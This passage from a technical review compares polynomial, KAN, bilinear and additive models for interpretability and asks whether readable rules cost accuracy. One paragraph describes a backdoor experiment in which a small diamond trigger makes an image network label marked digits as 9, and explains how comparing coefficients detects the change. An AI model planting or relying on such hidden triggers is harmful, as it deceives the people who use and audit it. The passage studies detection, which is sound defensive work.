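The patch results are surprisingly good. According to the paper, each patch produces a single number, so the second model must distinguish ten kinds of clothing using weighted sums of only four numbers. The first model can express every rule the second can, yet it scored 3.8 points lower. Restricting a model can improve its accuracy on new data, but the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary across repeated runs, and this result needs independent replication. The formula for each class would still have about 78,000 terms.

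The text experiment, which aimed to detect hate speech in tweets, shows that an exact polynomial can still be unreadable. With word frequencies as inputs, each coefficient refers to actual words, but the best F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) was 0.49. Averaged word vectors raised it to 0.71, but the 5,151 coefficients then refer to dimensions of the vectors, which have no plain meaning. The researchers had filtered and rebalanced the tweets, and they warn against comparing the 0.71 directly with the original competition's winning score of 0.65. Without rebalancing, their best score was 0.63.

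To summarise a polynomial, Aldana-Bobadilla and colleagues divide each coefficient among its variables in proportion to their powers and add up the shares. This measure can fail badly. For

f(x) = x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂² − 1 = (x₁ − x₂)² − 1

each variable gets 1 from its square and −1 from the interaction, a total of zero. Yet the class depends entirely on the difference between them. Like any sum of raw coefficients, the measure also changes with the origin and units.

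### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Some rules are short without being polynomials, such as the diamond rule |x₁| + |x₂| − 1. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are designed for this wider class. An ordinary network has a learned weight on each connection and a fixed nonlinear function in each unit. In a KAN, each connection has its own learned function of one variable, and the units only add. One layer can represent the diamond, with |x₁| on one connection and |x₂| on the other. Two layers can represent the product x₁x₂. The first forms x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the second squares them and takes a quarter of the difference, as in the formula for ab.

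The name comes from a 1950s theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. They showed that every continuous function of several variables on a bounded box can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. These one-variable functions aren't guaranteed to be readable and can be extremely jagged.

Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues introduced KANs in their modern form in 2024. The functions a KAN learns are splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. After training, a user can prune weak connections, plot the remaining curves and replace each with a symbol such as sin or exp, if one fits well. Liu and colleagues claimed that small KANs could match or beat larger ordinary networks at fitting formulas, and that scientists could read the results. *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison* (2024) later tested the two types of network, matched for size and computation.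 Ordinary networks generally did better. KANs were better at representing symbolic formulas, but giving ordinary networks spline functions removed most of that advantage.

Replacing a curve with a symbol is also risky when the data cover a narrow range. Between −0.5 and 0.5, sin(t) and t − t³/6 differ by less than 0.0003, so noisy data can't separate them. But at t = 3, sin(t) is 0.14 and t − t³/6 is −1.5. Errors in one layer's symbols also change the next layer's inputs. Several recent papers focus on replacing curves with symbols, including *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2025) and *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026). *Symbolic-KAN* (2026) builds discrete symbols into the network itself.

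### Stacking bilinear layers

A single bilinear layer can't match the accuracy of deeper networks on harder problems, so the next step is to stack several. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained such stacks, which they call χ-nets, on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Layers | Highest degree | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
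| 1 | 2 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The χ-nets were 1.5 to 2.2 points less accurate at every depth, despite the abstract's claim of equal accuracy. The three-layer network has fewer than a million weights, but its polynomial for a 32 × 32 greyscale image could have about 3 × 10¹⁹ monomials when written out.

Dooms and colleagues instead simplified the network in its factorised form. Their algorithm ranks the directions within each layer by how much they contribute to the whole network and removes the least important. It could discard about 70% of them without reducing accuracy. In the first two layers, about 90% of the squared size of the weights, or a similar norm, came from products with the constant input, which are linear. So although the formula has degree 8, much of the network probably behaves like a quadratic. This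 made it possible to trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like digits.

An analyst can also compute a deep network's low-degree coefficients exactly. A product's terms of degree 2 or less depend only on its factors' terms of degree 2 or less, so it is safe to drop everything higher after each layer. The resulting formula can still be a poor classifier. With s = x₁ + x₂, the small squaring network from earlier is

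((s + 1)² − 4)² − 1 = s⁴ + 4s³ − 2s² − 12s + 8

At s = 2, the full polynomial is 24, while its quadratic part is −24.

### Normalisation and attention

Most deep networks also normalise their hidden values, dividing them by their typical size r to keep training stable. Dooms and colleagues used an average size that is fixed after training, so they could absorb it into the weights. Language models usually compute r afresh for each input. A quadratic layer then gives

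xᵀQx/r² + w·x/r + b

Multiplying by r², which is positive, keeps the sign and gives xᵀQx + r(w·x) + br². The first term is a polynomial, and so is the last, because r² is an average of squares. But r is a square root, so the whole expression is generally not a polynomial unless w is zero.

Attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different words, normally uses exponentials. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) describes a polynomial version. This version computes two tables of inner products between words, multiplies them entry by entry and uses the result to weight the words' values. The entries of each table have degree 2 and the values have degree 1, so one attention layer has degree 5, and two in sequence can reach degree 25.

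Neural networks built from polynomials can predict text reasonably well. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained models with about 500 million weights and found that the polynomial version needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Allowing for differences in speed and size, Riggs estimates that it is between 15% worse and 10% better, and smaller models did much worse. The models normalised some values inside attention, so they weren't entirely polynomial. One reply under the post concedes that analysing the models term by term would fail because the number of terms grows exponentially.

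*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, which rewrites an entire ordinary transformer as one linear operator. But the operator changes with the input, so it explains the model's output for one input at a time, much like the linear function in one region of a ReLU network.

Polynomial models allow some exact analysis without expansion. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between two models' full sets of coefficients, working one layer at a time. This similarity is 1 exactly when one model's output is a positive multiple of the other's, even if their weights differ. A lower value doesn't prove that two classifiers disagree, since different polynomials can make the same predictions. They weight the coefficients to match average behaviour on random Gaussian inputs, which don't resemble photographs or text.

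They tested it on a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a network's prediction. After training on images of house numbers, some marked with a small black diamond, a network labelled 96% of marked images as 9 and still did well on clean ones. They compared copies of the network saved before and after this training, and measured how much more similar copies were within each group than between groups. The gap was 0.09 for outputs on clean images, 0.24 for the coefficients and 0.43 for the coefficients of digit 9 alone. It was 0.62 for outputs on marked images, but an investigator would need to know the trigger to make that comparison.

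The comparison needs a copy of the network from before the attack, and it detects a change without showing what the change does. The network in this test had only one bilinear layer, so an analyst could subtract the two quadratics for digit 9 and look for the diamond in the eigenvectors of the difference. A two-layer attention model of degree 25 has no single matrix to decompose.

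## Does a readable rule cost accuracy?

Networks of stacked bilinear layers were about two points less accurate than ReLU networks at reading house numbers. On tabular data, where each column is a named measurement such as age or income, using a readable rule often reduces accuracy only slightly, although this depends on how short the rule has to be. The reduction is usually larger on images and text, because a model first has to learn useful variables from the pixels or words.

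### The dispute over a trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful variables. On such data, Rudin argues, simple classifiers such as logistic regression often do about as well as neural networks or boosted trees, once an analyst has prepared the data well. (Boosted trees are sums of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the ones before it.)

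Rudin gives the example of predicting whether someone released from jail will be arrested again. A list of three if-then rules using age and the number of past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that needs over 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of those inputs, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, so COMPAS may do worse in practice than in tests.

Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data and in their own assumptions, a benefit that a benchmark with fixed data can't measure. The most accurate models the team ended up with were sparse.

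Other researchers, including Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (2022), assume that interpretable systems suffer from the trade-off. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep networks generally do best where data is plentiful. A trade-off is most plausible for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where the model has to learn its own variables. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains on such tasks, so the two sides disagree mostly about tabular data.

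### SPAM

Dubey and colleagues wanted a polynomial classifier that could handle far more variables than a full expansion allows. At order 2, their Scalable Polynomial Additive Model (SPAM) starts from

f(x) = b + w·x + λ₁(u₁·x)² + … + λᵣ(uᵣ·x)²

where training chooses b, w, the vectors u and the numbers λ. This is the sum of squares that eigenvectors give for any quadratic, but limited to r squares. Order 3 adds cubes. The coefficient of xⱼxₖ is 2 Σᵢ λᵢuᵢⱼuᵢₖ, so an analyst can compute one interaction without listing the rest.

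Limiting r greatly reduces memory use. One of the data sets, a collection of newsgroup posts, has 146,016 word variables, which form 10.7 billion pairs. With r = 100, the vectors would need only 14.6 million weights. Multiple classes share the vectors u, but each class has its own λ's.

Dubey and colleagues then changed the inputs, so the final rule is no longer a polynomial. In the order-2 terms, they replaced each input x with √|x|, keeping its sign. The product of 0.5 and 0.6 becomes √0.30 ≈ 0.55 instead of 0.30, which keeps interactions on the same scale as single variables. But x² also becomes |x|, so if the inputs can be negative, this version can represent the diamond rule |x₁| + |x₂| − 1 exactly but not the circle.

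A second version, SPAM-Neural, first passes each input through its own small network. The model's interactions are products of two learned curves, which a reader can plot but not write as a short formula.

The table gives results on their four tabular data sets. Lower scores are better for housing. The credit column gives the chance that the model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so random guessing would score 0.5.

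| Model | House prices (error) | Credit risk | Forest cover | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.735 | 0.791 | 72.5% | 82.4% |
| SPAM, order 2 | 0.647 | 0.794 | 77.3% | 84.7% |
| SPAM, order 3 | 0.641 | 0.795 | 80.7% | 85.2% |
| SPAM-Neural, order 2 | 0.491 | 0.801 | 77.7% | – |
| SPAM-Neural, order 3 | 0.487 | 0.802 | 88.6% | – |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.443 | 0.793 | 88.6% | 76.8% |
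| Neural network | 0.501 | 0.794 | 96.9% | 84.9% |

On credit risk, a plain linear rule is almost as accurate as anything else, as Rudin would predict. On house prices, the version of SPAM with an algebraic formula had an error 29% higher than the network's. SPAM-Neural beat the network but not the boosted trees. The abstract's claim that SPAM matches both the network and the trees is therefore too strong.

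On forest cover, giving SPAM-Neural eight curves per input raised its accuracy to 94.1%, still below the network's. Cotter and colleagues also found that low-degree polynomials did badly on forest data. XGBoost beat both versions of SPAM on six of nine other data sets. On one of those six, the particle physics data set Higgs, XGBoost got 23.3% of cases wrong and SPAM-Neural got 27.5% wrong.

### Testing SPAM's explanations on people

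Dubey and colleagues also tested whether people could predict a model's output from its explanation, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed. Each participant first saw eight photographs of birds, four for each of two predicted species, with the seven largest terms behind each prediction. They then saw only the terms for new birds and had to say which species the model had chosen. Each experiment had 150 participants.

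People were right 71% of the time with SPAM, 67% with a linear model and 65% with LIME's explanations of a neural network, compared with 50% for guessing. A SPAM explanation included about three pairs of variables on average, so it contained more variables than a linear one of the same length. The extra variables probably don't explain SPAM's advantage over LIME, because longer explanations made people less accurate with both methods.

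However, participants saw only the seven terms that mattered most for a given bird, and those terms could differ from bird to bird. The accuracy scores are for the full model. On the same bird data, a model trained with an L1 penalty could drop 94% of the possible pairwise products and stay competitive, but about 2,300 products remained.

### Current tabular methods

XGBoost is no longer a demanding baseline. Many of the best methods are now tabular foundation models, networks pretrained on large numbers of mostly artificial tables. They take a new table's training rows as part of their input and predict without retraining.

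*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) rates methods by Elo, a system from chess in which a method with a 400-point lead should win about 10 of every 11 comparisons. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a larger benchmark, BeyondArena, and *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports BeyondArena results for 41 methods on 98 classification data sets. The last column gives an estimate of how much lower, on average, the error of the best method on each data set was.

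| Method | Elo | Average rank | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,405 | 8.5 | 9.7% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,206 | 16.9 | 19.7% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,169 | 18.7 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 962 | 28.9 | 27.6% |
| Linear | 949 | 29.4 | 31.0% |

All the models except Kumo-Tabular were tuned and averaged over several settings. Going by the Elo ratings, CatBoost would beat the linear model on about 78% of data sets, and Kumo-Tabular would on about 93%. So a linear rule is less accurate on typical tables. But a tiny win counts as much as a large one in Elo, and linear models still do very well on a few data sets. When high ranks are given more weight, their average rank is 16.6, better than the 22.0 for random forests. *Beyond IID* found that tuned traditional methods beat the openly available foundation models on large or grouped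 data.

A sum of curves and pairwise surfaces is more flexible than a linear rule. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested such a model on the 300 data sets of the TALENT benchmark. Without tuning, it ranked 7th of 32 methods on both two-class and multi-class problems, and 11th of 29 on regression. This is good evidence that additive structure reduces accuracy only slightly, although only 39 of the 300 data sets met Erickson and colleagues' stricter criteria.

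The additive model also lost less accuracy on some unfamiliar inputs. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed whole regions from the training data of 22 regression problems and tested on those regions. The additive model's score fell less than that of LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, on 18 of the 22. Two data sets account for over 60% of the average difference, but the median difference was also in the additive model's favour, at 0.12 in R².

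Pairwise models may be much harder to read than their structure suggests. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces in popular pairwise models are too irregular to check against knowledge of the subject. Koike restricts each surface to a single smooth bump. On six data sets, the restricted models performed nearly as well as ordinary pairwise models, which suggests that some of the irregular detail is unnecessary.

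Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 data sets and found that neither type of model consistently outperformed the other. The additive models remained competitive, particularly on smaller data sets.

### Polynomial regression as a replacement for networks

In *Polynomial Regression as an Alternative to Neural Nets*, Cheng, Matloff and colleagues (2018) make the bolder claim that neural networks are essentially polynomial regression, so analysts could routinely fit polynomials instead. They argue that a polynomial can approximate each hidden unit's function, and that the degree then grows from layer to layer.

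The two methods are still not equivalent. A network of squaring units can represent only some of the polynomials that regression can fit, and a ReLU network can only approximate a polynomial, and only over a limited range.

The experiments look impressive at first. The table gives the best accuracy for each method on five classification tasks, with another figure for comparison.

| Task | Polynomial | Network | For comparison |
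|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | 90.3% | 78.3% | – |
| Forest cover | 80% | 72% | 96.9% (Dubey and colleagues' network) |
| Completing an online course | 98.7% | 97.5% | 97.3% (predicting that nobody does) |
| Brain cancer survival | 65.6% | 65.9% | 50.1% (always predicting the larger class) |
| Kidney cancer survival | 82.9% | 71.7% | 83.7% (predicting that everyone survives) |

The forest result suggests the networks were poor. The network in the table had two hidden layers of only five units each, and a reader of the paper reported getting 75% with another network. On kidney cancer, the polynomial beat the networks by 11 points but did slightly worse than predicting survival for every patient. The experiments show only that polynomials can beat small or badly trained networks.

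Cheng, Matloff and colleagues also report receiving the objection that polynomials can take huge values near the edges of the data. They reply that networks must have the same problem, but far from the data a ReLU network grows only linearly, while a degree-4 polynomial can grow with the fourth power of the distance. In their test on athletes' rankings, scaled from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.07 at degree 1 and 87 at degree 4, compared with 0.08 for the network. They usually found degree 2 sufficient, and their software ran out of memory on some larger expansions.

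### Handwritten digits

Polynomial-kernel SVMs were once among the best classifiers for images of digits. In 1995, Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik tested them on 16 × 16 images of digits from US mail. The error was 12.0% at degree 1, 4.7% at degree 2 and between 4.2% and 4.4% at degrees 3 to 7. On a larger collection with 60,000 training images, a degree-4 polynomial had an error of 1.1%. This matched a convolutional network of the time, a type of network that applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image.

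In 2002, Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf reduced the error on MNIST to 0.56% with a degree-9 kernel by adding slightly shifted copies of images to the training data. By 2012, Dan Cireşan and colleagues had reached 0.23% by combining 35 convolutional networks. On the 10,000 test images, that is 23 errors instead of 56.

The polynomials lost little accuracy on digits, but the accurate ones were far too long to read. At degree 9, a polynomial in 784 pixels can have about 3 × 10²⁰ monomials. Cheng, Matloff and colleagues later reached 98.7% accuracy with quadratics in the images' first 100 principal components. Each digit's polynomial still has 5,150 terms, and each variable combines all the pixels.

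### Pixels and words as variables

A shorter polynomial in pixels would still be hard to interpret, because no single pixel has a fixed meaning. A blood pressure column holds the same measurement for every patient, but the pixel in row 14, column 14 may be part of a stroke in one image of a 7 and background in the next. If a vertical stroke one pixel wide moves one pixel to the right, it covers none of its original pixels, although a person sees the same digit.

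A polynomial therefore has to repeat a pattern for every position. Detecting two dark pixels side by side anywhere in a 28 × 28 image takes 756 products, one for each horizontal pair. Physicists could average the Ising coefficients over positions, but photographs don't have that exact symmetry between positions. *Tensor Polynomial Additive Model* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) keeps an image as a grid instead of flattening it into a list, which reduces the number of weights but doesn't give a pixel a fixed meaning.

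A network can also supply the variables. For the bird photographs, Dubey and colleagues trained a convolutional network to predict 278 attributes, such as the shape of the beak, and applied SPAM to its predictions. At order 2, SPAM identified 77.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.8% for a neural network given the same attributes. Using a readable rule for the final step did not reduce accuracy, but how the convolutional network predicted attributes such as "curved beak" from pixels remained unreadable.

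Words are better variables than pixels because a word means roughly the same thing wherever it appears. This may be why SPAM did as well as a network on the newsgroup posts. But both models received only weighted word counts, so neither could use word order. For example, "not good, but cheap" and "good, but not cheap" would have produced identical inputs.

### Making the comparison fair

The polynomial and the models it is compared with should get the same tuning effort. Erickson and colleagues try one default and 200 random settings for most models, score each by eight-fold cross-validation and allow up to an hour per setting on each training split. They find that using a single validation split instead underestimates every model's performance and favours models that already average several others. Averaging several polynomials keeps the rule explicit if the analyst averages their decision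 functions instead of their predicted probabilities, because the result is a single polynomial of the same degree.

An analyst should also be free to improve the inputs, as Rudin's team did in New York. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that further feature engineering, which they leave out of their tests, could change the rankings. Any new variables should be available to every model, and they count towards the readable rule's length if a reader has to work them out.

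Reports of a rule's accuracy should also give its length, measured by the number of terms, the number of variables in each term and, for additive models, the number of curves and surfaces. Koike reports accuracy against the number of components a reader has to inspect. The equivalent for a polynomial would be its accuracy with 5, 10, 20 and 50 terms. The terms would be chosen and refitted on training data, and the accuracy measured on new cases.

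The accuracy of the version people read matters most. If a report prints ten terms of a 729-term polynomial, it should give the accuracy of those ten terms alone, alongside the accuracy of the full polynomial and of always predicting the larger class. A hospital can then see how many extra errors per thousand patients it would have to accept to use a rule its doctors can check.
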